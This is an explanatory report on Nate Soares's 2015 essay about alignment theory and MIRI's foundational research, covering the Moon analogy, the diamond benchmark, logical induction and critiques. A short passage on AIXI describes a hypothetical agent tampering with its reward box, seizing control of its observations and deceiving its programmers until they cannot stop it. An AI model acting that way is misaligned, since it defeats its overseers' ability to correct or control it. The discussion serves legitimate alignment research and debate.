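# Nate Soares's "Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory" and MIRI's case for foundational research

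## What does the essay claim, and how does the Moon comparison support it?

*Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* is an essay by Nate Soares about which kinds of research the AI safety field should invest in next. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of AI systems more intelligent than people. MIRI (2016) said it aimed to understand such systems more deeply and formally, to help other researchers design them to serve human interests. It published the essay on 31 December 2015, the last day of its winter fundraiser, in a series introducing the ideas behind its research. Soares thanked Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, for the idea. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, reprinted the essay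 two days later (Soares, 2016).

The essay argues for work on alignment theory, the study of how anyone could, even in principle, direct a powerful AI system towards a chosen goal. Soares uses an extended comparison with a flight to the Moon to explain what alignment theory is and why it differs from other safety work.

### Four kinds of work

Soares asks the reader to imagine a people who learned to fly before they had calculus or a firm understanding of how bodies move in space, and who now want to put someone on the Moon safely. They need a rocket with enough thrust, which corresponds to making AI more capable. The edge of space stands for the line between narrow and general intelligence, and Soares grants that both boundaries are fuzzy. The mission also needs several things besides thrust.

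It needs a rocket that does not explode. Safety engineering is the work of making a built system acceptably safe, and for a rocket this means materials with a wide margin for error, escape systems and life support. For AI, Soares's examples are software whose inner workings people can inspect, systems that fail gracefully when someone feeds them hostile inputs, and early warnings for operators. Soares calls this "indispensable work" and holds that nobody can separate it from building the system. Aerospace firms do not keep a committee of ethicists looking over the engineers' shoulders; some of the engineers simply spend their days on the failsafes. (The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had used "AI safety engineering" more broadly, to include systems that can prove their safety to outsiders. Some of that work would count as alignment theory in Soares's scheme.)

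The mission also needs a landing site. For AI, target selection means deciding what a powerful system should be used for, which is a question of ethics and values. A lunar programme would build telescopes to pick a spot, and it would also want a lander that can change its target late, as new information comes in. Soares likewise expects philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers to settle some ethical questions soon and leave others to the future.

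In the Moon comparison, alignment theory corresponds to working out the rocket's route, assuming that the rocket flies and that somebody has chosen a destination. MIRI's text of the essay defines it as research into "how in principle to direct a powerful AI system" towards a given goal. This is narrower than what most people now mean by "alignment", which includes training existing models to behave well and testing whether they do.

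Soares adds strategy research as a fourth kind of work near the end of the essay. A country in a cold war and a space race would want game theorists to make sure that its Moon programme did not set off a nuclear war, and diplomats to negotiate treaties on the use of space. The AI counterpart is work on coordination, politics and the course of AI development.

The division matters because the third item, alignment theory, is easy to overlook. People who hear "AI safety" tend to think of failsafes or ethics. Soares holds that a civilisation could do well at both and still miss the Moon. With enough tenacity it might reach space by trial and error, and only then discover that it doesn't know how to get to a particular destination. A footnote illustrates this with a planet under permanent cloud, where only the Sun and the Moon show through. Its inhabitants might understand motion on the ground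 perfectly well without knowing that the same laws hold in the sky.

### The cannonball

Soares suggests that the first theorists in such a world should start with a cannon rather than a rocket, and ask at what angle and speed it would have to fire a ball to put it into a stable orbit around a perfectly spherical Earth with no air. He does not give the answer, but it is short, and working through it shows what kind of knowledge he has in mind.

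For a ball to circle the Earth at ground level, gravity has to bend its path exactly as much as the Earth's surface curves. With *g* for the acceleration of gravity (9.8 metres per second squared) and *R* for the Earth's radius (about 6,370 km), the condition is *v*²/*R* = *g*, so *v* = √(*gR*), or about 7.9 km/s. At that speed, the ball falls 4.9 metres in one second, and the ground beneath it drops away by the same amount. To escape the Earth's gravity entirely, the ball needs enough kinetic energy for the whole climb. That gives ½*v*² = *gR*, so *v* = √(2*gR*), or about 11.2 km/s.

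| Direction of fire | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Below 7.9 km/s | The ball hits the ground |
| Horizontal | 7.9 km/s | It circles at ground level, once every 84 minutes |
| Horizontal | Between 7.9 and 11.2 km/s | It swings out on an ellipse and returns to the cannon |
| Upwards, at any slant | Below 11.2 km/s | It comes back down |
| Horizontal or upwards | Above 11.2 km/s | It escapes |

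The fourth row is the surprising one. No cannon on the ground, however powerful, can put a ball into a lasting orbit by pointing upwards. Such an orbit is a closed loop, so the ball has to return to its starting point moving in the same direction as when it left. A ball that left the ground rising would have to come back up through the ground. A rocket avoids this by firing its engine again once it is high up, and by using most of its thrust to gain sideways speed. People who had worked only on fuel and hulls would have no reason to expect that.

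For a Moon mission, the same two lines of algebra give the approximate launch speed needed and show how sensitive the result is to small changes in it. Ignoring the Moon's gravity, a ball fired straight up at 11.0 km/s climbs roughly 190,000 km, about half the distance to the Moon, and falls back. At 11.1 km/s, about 1 per cent faster, it climbs more than 400,000 km, which is beyond the Moon's distance. The calculation also leaves out air, an engine that burns its fuel gradually, and the Moon's motion, which carries it some 40 degrees across the sky during a three-day flight. Nor does it cover landing, since a ball that reached the Moon would hit it at over 2 km/s. All of these can be added to the simple model, but only once there is a model to add them to.

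Yudkowsky later developed the comparison at much greater length in a fictional dialogue, "The Rocket Alignment Problem", which appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong (2018) on 4 October 2018. Soares's essay began as an attempt to turn an early draft of this dialogue into an essay. In the finished version on MIRI's site, a sceptic named Alfonso asks Beth, who works at the "Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute", why anyone concerned with spaceplanes would study cannons. Beth answers that people have plotted the flight of cannonballs for centuries, so they have the mathematics to say exactly how a given shot would hit the ground. But her colleagues cannot even prove that a rocket with realistic, varying thrust, flying through realistic air, will not travel round the Earth in a square.

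Beth defends idealisation better than the essay does. She complains that realistic proposals are too loosely specified to criticise. Someone shows her a flowchart of gears and rudders, she explains why the rocket might miss, and the designer replies that this rocket won't do that. A simplified problem is precise enough that a critic can show the designer what the design would actually do in the case they both described, and the designer can agree and change it. Alfonso also raises the objection most engineers would start with, that the pilot can keep the Moon in the window and steer. Beth suspects that steering fins stop working high up (they do, because there is no air to push against), so a pilot could make small corrections to a nearly correct course but could not turn round from a badly wrong one.

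Her main inference is that anyone able to plot a real Moon landing would find the cannonball question easy, so failing to answer it is alarming. For rockets that is plainly right, because the cannonball question is a special case of the landing problem. We know this thanks to Newton, but in AI somebody has to argue separately that a given toy problem is a simplified piece of the real one and not just a different hard problem.

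### Why alignment theory next

The comparison shows, at most, that a field can need a theory which building things will not supply. Whether the field should put its next dollar there is a further question, and Soares has a further argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. AI smarter than people may be many decades away and may look little like existing software. This makes it hard to know which safety engineering would be useful now.
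2. Human values are hard to specify, so it is also hard to pick out productive research in moral theory.
3. Alignment theory is abstract enough that its results could carry over to many kinds of future system, and formal enough that researchers can tell when they have made progress.
4. The other kinds of work are growing already.

Soares supports the last step with a list of new activity. AI engineers had begun to accept safety as part of their job, and a large AI conference was about to hold a workshop on ethics. On strategy, he names two groups already at work, AI Impacts and the Global Priorities Project, and two new research centres that would soon join them. Earlier that year, in a summer fundraising post, MIRI (2015) had called 2015 "an astounding year for AI safety engineering".

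Steps 1 and 2 give reasons why safety engineering and moral theory are hard to do well in advance, but Soares gives no such reason against strategy research. He puts it behind alignment theory only because other people were taking care of it. That reason depends on who was funding what at the end of 2015, and it could stop applying within a few years even if nothing is wrong with the theory. The argument depends most on step 3, which is awkward because a more abstract result might cover more systems but may tell you less about any one of them.

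Soares's conclusion is fairly modest. Alignment research "still seems largely under-served", and it is the area Soares most wants to see grow next, through new groups and larger teams at MIRI, UC Berkeley, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and elsewhere. Soares makes a stronger claim about programming an immensely powerful computer to reliably pursue even a simple goal, such as making as much diamond as possible. Being able to do this would be a major advance, and it does not look to Soares like a "basic insight that we can safely skip over".

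Soares describes safety engineering, moral theory, strategy and collaboration-building as important parts of the project, welcomes the money going to them, and doesn't rank them below theoretical research. He doesn't ask anyone to stop building until the theory is complete, and notes in a footnote that nobody would halt a space programme to wait for physicists to unify quantum mechanics and general relativity. MIRI stood to gain from the essay's conclusion, which appeared on the last day of a funding drive. But Soares also recommends that other institutions expand, naming them, and compares MIRI's approach to rockets in a world where somebody should also be looking into space elevators.

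### Objections to the comparison

A reader of the 2015 essay disputed its premise on the forum that later carried the dialogue. The reader wrote that we don't need to imagine a world with rockets and no calculus, because rockets have existed since at least the tenth century. (The sentence the reader quoted had "jet-propelled flight", but the published text now has "heavier-than-air flight", presumably as a result.) The reader also argued that getting people to the Moon safely took pretty much the same work as getting them there at all, and that nobody flew a rocket to the Moon, or even made rockets into really effective weapons, before calculus and celestial mechanics.

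If AI is like that, the case for funding alignment theory separately is weaker, since the people building powerful systems would have to develop the theory anyway. Soares concedes part of this when he admits that designing a working rocket without calculus would be enormously difficult. He also grants in a footnote, missing from the forum copy where the reader commented, that a formal account of logical uncertainty (roughly, how to reason about mathematical facts one has not had time to work out) might improve AI capabilities as well as alignment. Theory that improves both creates a second problem, because it could bring forward the systems it is meant to make safe.

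I think the history is weak evidence, though. Newton published his mechanics in 1687, well over two centuries before anyone built a rocket that could reach space. Rocket engineers therefore never had to choose between inventing the theory and doing without it, and we can't learn from real spaceflight what they would have done. The footnote about the cloudy planet describes a case where one kind of knowledge exists without the other, and AI developers have since built very capable systems without a theory of logical uncertainty.

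Another weakness of the comparison is that a missed Moon shot loses only one rocket. Engineers can test rockets and simulate their flights, and they can find out whether conditions are strange at high altitude by sending things there. Readers of Yudkowsky's dialogue made this point, and it also applies to the essay. The comparison shows what sort of knowledge is missing, but not why anyone must have it before the first launch. That requires another premise, that a mistake with a sufficiently powerful AI system could be impossible to undo, and neither text argues for it. Beth's only stated reason for urgency is that the trajectory problem will probably take the longest.

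The reader who brought up the tenth century made the complaint more sharply, saying that by the essay's own analogy, MIRI resembled Chinese philosophers of that period trying to work out the safety of the Apollo missions' Saturn V rocket from what they knew about fire arrows. A defender of the essay replied that this common criticism mistook the kind of work MIRI was doing. In the defender's view, MIRI was more like Chinese mathematicians of the time studying calculus and gravity, which would have been difficult but much easier than doing safety engineering on a Saturn V centuries early.

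The reply fairly describes what MIRI was trying to do, and it fits step 1 of the argument for priority, which is itself a warning against designing safeguards for machines nobody can yet describe. But it assumes that the mathematicians have picked the right subject. A tenth-century scholar had no way of knowing to look for calculus. Soares acknowledges that fruitful lines of research would have to compete with fruitless ones, such as the study of aether, and that it may not be obvious beforehand which are which. MIRI's candidates for the role calculus played were logical uncertainty, decision theory and how a reasoner could come to trust its own reasoning.

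## Why did MIRI study logic and decision theory instead of existing AI systems?

MIRI wanted to be able to explain in advance why a smarter-than-human system would behave as its builders intended. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), MIRI's first research agenda, held that work could begin at once on only one part of that explanation, the theoretical task of stating precisely what problem the system is supposed to solve. The other part, showing why a particular design will solve that problem, has to wait until there is a design.

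They did not think that testing could replace the explanation. In their example, a 2002 experiment, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds better designs out of random variations) design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without the capacitors a human engineer would have relied on. Engineers testing on a simulated board would have left out radio waves as irrelevant, and so would never have seen that this could happen. Soares expected much larger surprises of the same kind from a system cleverer than its testers.

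### How MIRI chose its problems

Soares described the selection method in *MIRI's Approach*, a post that MIRI (2015) published on 27 July, five months before the essay. It begins by asking what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance if they had enormous computing power and only wanted the machine to do something very simple. MIRI then kept the problems that passed three filters:

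- **Tractable:** mathematicians can do productive work on the problem today.
- **Uncrowded:** ordinary research on making AI more capable is unlikely to deal with it.
- **Critical:** people could not safely hand the problem to a machine without having solved it themselves.

Soares considered the filters uncontroversial, but he expected people to dispute his claim that asking the opening question reveals problems whose solutions will make future AI safer, whatever its architecture.

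The "uncrowded" filter explains much of what MIRI left out. Many researchers were already working on neural networks, including tools for seeing inside them. The 2014 agenda also omits program verification, mainly because an active community was already studying it, though Soares and Fallenstein call it "absolutely crucial". The agenda used another filter that is missing from the 2015 list, that a problem should bear on aligned systems in particular and not just on intelligent ones. Although logic and decision theory are useful for AI in general, Soares and Fallenstein kept them because they expected progress there to help much more with aligned systems.

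### Chess before and after Shannon

Soares roughly divides the open problems of AI into those that people could solve by brute force on a big enough computer and those that they could not solve even with unlimited computing power. MIRI worked on the second kind, while most of the field, including deep learning, worked on making brute-force solutions to the first kind practical.

Chess was once a problem of the harder kind. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, had to be a hoax. He was right, but part of his reasoning was that each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move has to follow from another.

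Claude Shannon showed in a 1950 paper how a machine could get around this. The machine lists every legal move, every reply to each, and so on until every game has ended. It marks each final position as a win, a draw or a loss, then works backwards, assuming that each player always picks the best option. This yields perfect play. Shannon estimated that there are around 10¹²⁰ possible games, too many for any computer ever to search, but a practical program can search part of the tree of moves and estimate the rest. IBM's Deep Blue did this when it won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and a match against him in 1997.

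Soares infers that if someone cannot explain how to write a program even for an arbitrarily large computer, they are probably missing a concept, as Poe was, and are not ready to write the practical version.

Soares offers other precedents for laying foundations early. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church fit well, because in 1936 they worked out what computers can and cannot do, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer. Andrey Kolmogorov fits less well, because gamblers and insurers had been using probability for centuries before he gave it axioms in 1933. Likewise, electronic computers already existed when Shannon was writing. Soares lists only successes, so his examples don't show how often such attempts fail.

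### The diamond benchmark

For alignment, the counterpart of writing a program that plays perfect chess is writing one that makes as much diamond as possible. The program would run on a computer the size of Jupiter with access to the internet, laboratories and robotic factories. Its goal would be to fill the universe with diamond, defined as carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The exercise ignores any harm done in getting the carbon.

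AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent with unlimited computing power. Its hypotheses about the world are computer programs, any of which might be producing everything it observes. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ), so simpler programs count for more. AIXI discards the programs that conflict with its observations and picks the plan with the highest expected reward according to the rest.

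Suppose a box shows the agent pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A bounded version of AIXI would become extremely good at answering. Soares adds that the box has to be indestructible, and a toy case shows why. Say two programs still fit everything the agent has observed, one 10 bits long and the other 13, so their weights are 8 to 1. They predict the same result if the agent answers the next question, but different results if it pries the box open and resets the score counter.

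| Surviving program | Share of weight | Predicted score for answering | Predicted score for prying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 8/9 | 60 | 0 |
| 13 bits | 1/9 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Weighted average | | 60 | 111 |

The agent tries to pry the box open. If the box is indestructible, the agent scores nothing, which refutes the 13-bit program, and it goes back to answering questions. If the box breaks open, the agent has no further reason to answer questions.

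In both cases, the agent runs the two programs and reads off a number, without needing to know what is going on inside them. The method works for a score but not for diamond, because diamond has no such number for the agent to read. A supervisor could press a reward button whenever the agent seemed to be making diamond, but that would give the agent another device to tamper with. Soares and Fallenstein expected a capable agent of this type to seize control of its own observations. If the programmers punished it for trying, they would give it a reason to deceive them until they could no longer stop it.

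A real diamond maker would therefore have to do something like this:

1. Build a model of the world that represents carbon atoms and covalent bonds.
2. Predict how the world would change under each plan.
3. Look inside each prediction, work out how much diamond it contains, and carry out the plan that leads to the most.

AIXI's programs don't help with the third step, because a program might predict every pixel of a camera feed without containing anything that a person or the agent could identify as a carbon atom.

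Suppose the programmers get past this and write a model in which atoms are the basic objects. The agent then learns some physics and adopts a better model, made of protons, neutrons and electrons. Its goal still refers to objects of the type "carbon atom", and the new model has none, so the agent calculates that every plan produces zero diamond. A chemist would know to look for nuclei with six protons, but the agent needs a general rule for translating its goal that also works for theories no physicist has thought of yet. Soares and Fallenstein call this the problem of ontology identification. People seem to manage it by starting with mid-sized things like rocks and adding smaller parts as they discover them. Soares did not know how to write that process as an algorithm, even for the Jupiter-sized computer.

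Readers of the LessWrong copy of *MIRI's Approach* questioned the assumption of unlimited computing power. Jacob Cannell argued that it could make the problem harder by tempting researchers to extrapolate a model of the world so far that its complexity explodes. Soares replied that one can always leave the extra power unused. Another commenter suggested that the puzzle about carbon atoms came from picturing an agent with a single true model. A system with limited resources would keep several models and switch between them as needed, so it would have to match "carbon atom" in one model to the right particles in another. The commenter expected AI developers to solve that problem anyway, because no general intelligence would work without a solution. If so, the problem does not meet MIRI's own criterion of being uncrowded, which seems a more serious objection than Cannell's.

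### What would a diamond maker prove?

Soares writes in the essay that meeting the diamond benchmark would complete "a large share" of alignment research, because much of the difficulty lies in understanding autonomous systems that are stable, tolerate errors and demonstrably pursue some goal or other. He thinks moving from diamond to a better goal is the smaller step.

A LessWrong reader found this hard to believe. A machine that turns everything into diamond is very close to the standard example of an AI disaster, the machine that turns everything into paperclips. Was Soares really saying that the paperclip machine was nearer to a safe AI than to the AI of 2015? The reply was that a system reliably pursuing a known, inhuman goal made up only a small minority of the disasters that worried MIRI's researchers. There were more ways to fail before getting that far:

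- People may not understand how the system encodes its goals, and so can only guess at them and change them indirectly.
- The goals may take a form that is unsafe in a very capable system, such as a reward to maximise.
- People may be able to specify a goal exactly but misjudge what they want.
- The system may behave safely at first and stop doing so after it, or its surroundings, have changed.
- People may build a system that pursues goals without realising it.

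Someone who could build a diamond maker would have only one problem left, which is that we don't know what we want. The reader accepted this and "lazily" put that problem at 20 per cent of the work. Nobody in the exchange was proposing to switch a diamond maker on.

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed a much more direct approach in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*. A neural network would learn what diamonds are from ordinary data. Its trainers would then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires or chairs, until it valued diamonds enough to protect that value. Turner wanted a system that makes a lot of diamond, because he thought a pure maximiser was "anti-natural". He listed a sudden shift in the system's picture of the world among the open questions.

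In a reply that October, Soares argued that any training demanding enough to produce general intelligence would also instil many other goals, and that there was no reason to expect the diamond goal to prevail once the system began to reflect on them. Even if the training partly succeeded, he wrote, nobody would learn from it how to aim an idealised mind at a target, which was the purpose of the exercise.

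Turner's proposal relies on the network to find the carbon atoms. If it worked, it would produce plenty of diamond, but still nobody could write the program for the Jupiter-sized computer. Whether that solves the problem depends on whether the goal was to make diamond or to understand how to write that program.

### A far digit of pi

The diamond maker also needs logic to predict the results of its plans. It is part of the world it is modelling, and smaller than that world, so it can't run its model to the end and has to estimate the output of calculations it hasn't finished.

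Standard probability theory does not allow uncertainty about facts that follow logically from what a reasoner already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi as an example. Let φ be the statement that this digit is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. The laws of probability require that whenever *A* implies *B*, Pr(*A*) ≤ Pr(*B*), so an ideal reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, and φ gets probability 0. Yet a sensible person who has not computed the digit gives φ a probability of 1/10, then changes it to 0 or 1 after doing the calculation, without observing anything new about the outside world.

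Garrabrant and colleagues, all at MIRI, proposed a standard for such guesses based on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. Over time, a slow theorem-prover proves or disproves more statements. A trader exploits the market if its possible profits are unlimited while its possible losses are limited. These profits and losses are calculated under every assignment of true and false that the theorems proved so far allow. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time (roughly, efficiently) exploits it.

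Suppose the market keeps selling "this digit is a 7" at 5 cents for digits of pi so far out that no efficient trader can calculate them in time. A trader can buy one share, wait for the theorem-prover to settle it, and then buy another. If the digits behave as though they were random, one share in ten pays a dollar, so the trader makes an average of 5 cents a share, forever. A market that meets the criterion can't allow this, so its price has to approach 10 cents. Traders also don't need to understand what they are trading. If a statement and its negation both cost 40 cents, anyone can buy the pair for 80 cents and be sure of getting a dollar.

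The paper's main result is an algorithm that meets the criterion, with proofs that any reasoner meeting it has many of the properties philosophers had asked for. Its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit, and it learns to recognise patterns of true statements well before the theorem-prover proves them. It also forms accurate beliefs about its own beliefs, which is difficult because of self-referential statements like "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today". If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and traders should buy. Otherwise it is false and they should sell, so no price is stable. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the paradox by requiring each trader's orders to vary continuously with the price, which guarantees a stable price.

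*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls this work the "crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature". Garrabrant and colleagues described the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is far too slow to use, there is no computable bound on how long its probabilities take to become good, and nobody can direct it to concentrate on one question. It also isn't guaranteed to give sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. This matters for decisions because a deterministic program will choose only one action, and comparing that action with the others means asking what would happen if the program had an output that it does not have.

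### Concepts, not accident prevention

In his essay on MIRI's site, Soares says the unsolved problem of logical uncertainty worries him because it limits how well people can analyse AI systems. He has no particular accident in mind, since a system that needs to reason about mathematics and can't is more likely to be useless than dangerous. But the best theories of rational agents assume that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. No real machine does, so the theories don't describe real machines. In his Moon comparison, calculus filled a similar gap by letting people discuss curved paths at all. Soares adds that many other alignment problems were stuck because there was no model of reasoners with limited time to think.

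This is a reasonable answer to the charge that MIRI was guarding against an unlikely accident. But it makes the value of the work harder to check, since there is no specific failure to look for in real systems.

Logical uncertainty was one topic in a larger programme. The 2014 agenda has three parts:

- **Highly reliable agent design** seeks an agent that dependably pursues whatever goal it has. It covers realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and reasoning about successors.
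- **Error tolerance** seeks an agent that lets people correct it. One toy problem is to give an agent preferences that make it shut down when somebody presses a button, without giving it any reason to cause or prevent the press.
- **Value specification** seeks a way for an agent to learn what people value. An agent trained on examples of happy people might otherwise conclude that it should build mechanical dolls that act happy.

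Reliable design takes up the most space because Soares and Fallenstein found the most questions there that they could already work on. In decision theory, they wanted a rule for identifying the best available action even when other agents, such as exact copies, are bound to make the same choice. They also asked how an agent could justifiably trust a smarter successor that reasons the same way. The agent cannot predict everything its successor will do, and Gödel's theorem rules out the obvious proof that their shared way of reasoning is sound.

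### Deconfusion

In 2018 MIRI named this rationale "deconfusion", which Soares defined in a research update as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said in the same update that without this concept MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

Soares uses infinity as an example. As a ten-year-old he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. He writes that the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Georg Cantor cleared this up in the nineteenth century by comparing infinite collections through pairing. If eight new objects are put in front of the whole numbers, the longer list still pairs off one to one with the whole numbers, so adding 8 doesn't change the size. Subtracting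 infinity from infinity has no single answer, because removing the even numbers from the whole numbers leaves infinitely many, while removing every number above 8 leaves only a few. By the age of twenty Soares could think clearly about infinity without being as good a mathematician as Cantor, because he could learn the concepts from others.

Soares thought that the concepts of "optimization" and "aiming" were still as confused as infinity was before Cantor. He wrote that if pressed to explain either word, he would have to be careful not to talk nonsense. He also saw no reason to expect AI developers to resolve this confusion in the course of building powerful systems, since evolution had produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Logical induction was the kind of progress he had in mind. It gave a clue to why people say "probably" about mathematics, though not a full explanation.

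A proof that an algorithm meets a criterion is the kind of "unambiguous progress" Soares hoped for in 2015. It is harder to tell whether such proofs have made anyone less confused about alignment. Soares acknowledged in 2018 that, for the moment, people had to judge this mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from concrete demonstrations.

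## Would such a theory apply to the AI systems that get built?

Soares expected a theory of ideal reasoning to help people build safer AI whatever its architecture. Jacob Cannell, who had questioned the assumption of unlimited computing power in the comments on MIRI's July 2015 post, doubted that a field like machine learning has such a theory.

Cannell compared AI to computer graphics. No computer can follow every ray of light through a scene, so graphics programmers take a few simple ideas, such as dividing space into boxes within boxes, and add many approximations for particular cases. They try new techniques and look at the results, without proving that the new ones beat the old. In Cannell's view, people who assume unlimited computing power avoid thinking about what efficient solutions look like. If the brain is already efficient, advanced AI will probably take the form of artificial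 brains, and Cannell asked whether MIRI's theory would cover those.

Soares answered that he wasn't looking for exact solutions either, since even AIXI only guesses at its environment. He objected to the step from "there is no exact answer" to "there are only heuristics". People who built expert systems (programs that applied improvised rules to databases of facts) in the 1970s could have made the same argument, and they would have been wrong. Judea Pearl and others then developed probabilistic graphical models, which draw an arrow from each cause to its effects and use the laws of probability to work out the rest.

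The older programs lacked a graphical model's ability to revise a conclusion without a special exception. Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of nights, a sprinkler runs on 30 per cent, independently of the rain, and either one wets the grass. The grass is then wet on 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44 per cent of mornings, so seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain from 20 per cent to 0.2/0.44, or about 45 per cent. If you then learn that the sprinkler ran, the probability falls back to 20 per cent, because the sprinkler accounts for the wet grass. A rule like "if the grass is wet, it probably rained" doesn't allow for this revision, so its author has to add an exception for sprinklers, then another for burst pipes.

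Cannell disputed the history, arguing that graphical models quickly replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis, while complex hand-made systems dominated robotics, computer vision and speech recognition for decades, until neural networks began to replace them. Speech recognition is a poor example, because it had relied since the 1980s on hidden Markov models, a simple kind of graphical model. But if Cannell is right about the rest, Pearl's work improved people's understanding of uncertainty without changing most of the systems they built, and a theory of logical uncertainty could do the same.

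Soares then imagined asking a programmer from the future how an advanced AI builds its model of the world. He expected the programmer to give a real explanation and walk through how the system discovers general relativity. He asked whether Cannell thought the programmer would instead say "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell replied further down the same thread on MIRI's post that the programmer would indeed be using neural networks, but with "pretty detailed knowledge of what the circuits are doing". Both expected the builders to understand their systems, but they disagreed about whether that understanding would come from theory worked out beforehand or from studying the networks.

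Cannell also proposed testing safety early, on a population of perhaps a hundred childlike AIs, and spreading the safest designs as the population grew more intelligent. Another commenter objected that this plan needs safety properties that still hold when the systems get more resources, and that someone must first be able to state those properties. Cannell replied that experiments at each scale were the best anyone could do, and asked whether we can guarantee the safety of future human populations.

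### The 2016 review

A year later, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker then called the Open Philanthropy Project, had to weigh this disagreement in deciding how much to fund MIRI. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results, preferring work by newer staff. MIRI sent five. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the other, a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about programs that reason about programs like themselves.

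Four technical advisers reviewed the work: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned anonymous reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. None of these eight saw the result that became *Logical Induction*, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed the result after a presentation.

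The reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". They made an exception for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

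MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because there was too little time for the necessary discussion. That is a reason to give the poor reviews less weight, but it isn't evidence that the research was good, since by MIRI's account bad research would have got the same reviews.

In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) conceded that people would probably be unable to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and that practical advanced systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". MIRI used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for expressing statements like "this program outputs 7", which made it the simplest setting for studying reasoners with limited time.

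One reviewer thought problems of self-reference were irrelevant to AI that relies on heuristics. Soares replied that if a heuristic approximates something that doesn't work, it probably won't work well either. For example, if an agent predicts its own next choice and then does the opposite, the prediction is wrong whether a theorem-prover or a neural network made it. Soares admitted there were good reasons to think nobody needed to solve such problems yet, but he didn't think the use of heuristics was one of them.

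Soares and the advisers agreed that, by default, people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the earliest smarter-than-human systems reason. In his account, they disagreed because he thought alignment would be much harder without that understanding, and that basic research could change which kind of powerful AI comes first. The second belief meant that MIRI did not have to make its theory fit whatever the industry was going to build anyway. But changing which kind of AI comes first was a lot to expect of an organisation with a budget of about $2 million a year.

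Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave it $500,000 instead. MIRI (2016) announced this as the largest grant it had received to date. Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving anything included uncertainty about its own assessment, the value of having more researchers in the field and a wider variety of them, and MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time senior staff had spent on the review.

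### From 20 per cent to 10

In 2017 Dewey published a fuller assessment of highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the part of MIRI's agenda to which all five results belonged. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for it. They found most of the results unpersuasive and not very faithful to MIRI's views, so Dewey fell back on a simpler case:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and for many plausible systems people won't be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
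2. Without a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. So without such a description a catastrophe is likely, and the way to avoid one is to understand deeply what we are doing.

Dewey agreed with much of this. He accepted that advanced AI could pass a point of no return and that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic. He found AIXI and other existing theories unsatisfying for mostly the same reasons as MIRI. He also thought people should be very worried if they couldn't describe an advanced system in a way that gave them confidence in it, but he doubted that HRAD would provide such a description.

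Dewey could find no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to fix a problem in it or to design it better. The obvious candidate was AIXI, which two accomplished machine learning researchers told him had inspired their work, but MIRI was promising much more than inspiration. Even a correct theory might use concepts that don't fit a neural network. For example, one could perhaps describe a network that predicts its inputs as an approximation of AIXI's method of prediction without learning anything about how the network might fail.

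HRAD also had few strong advocates among AI researchers. Dewey considered whether this was only because MIRI worked outside academia and didn't write in an academic style, but researchers at UC Berkeley had taken up other topics from the same agenda, such as AI that accepts correction. However, he thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, and few professional philosophers had taken it up, so computer scientists could also be overlooking good work for social reasons. He thought this less likely because the technical advisers, who knew both MIRI and the subject well, were also unconvinced.

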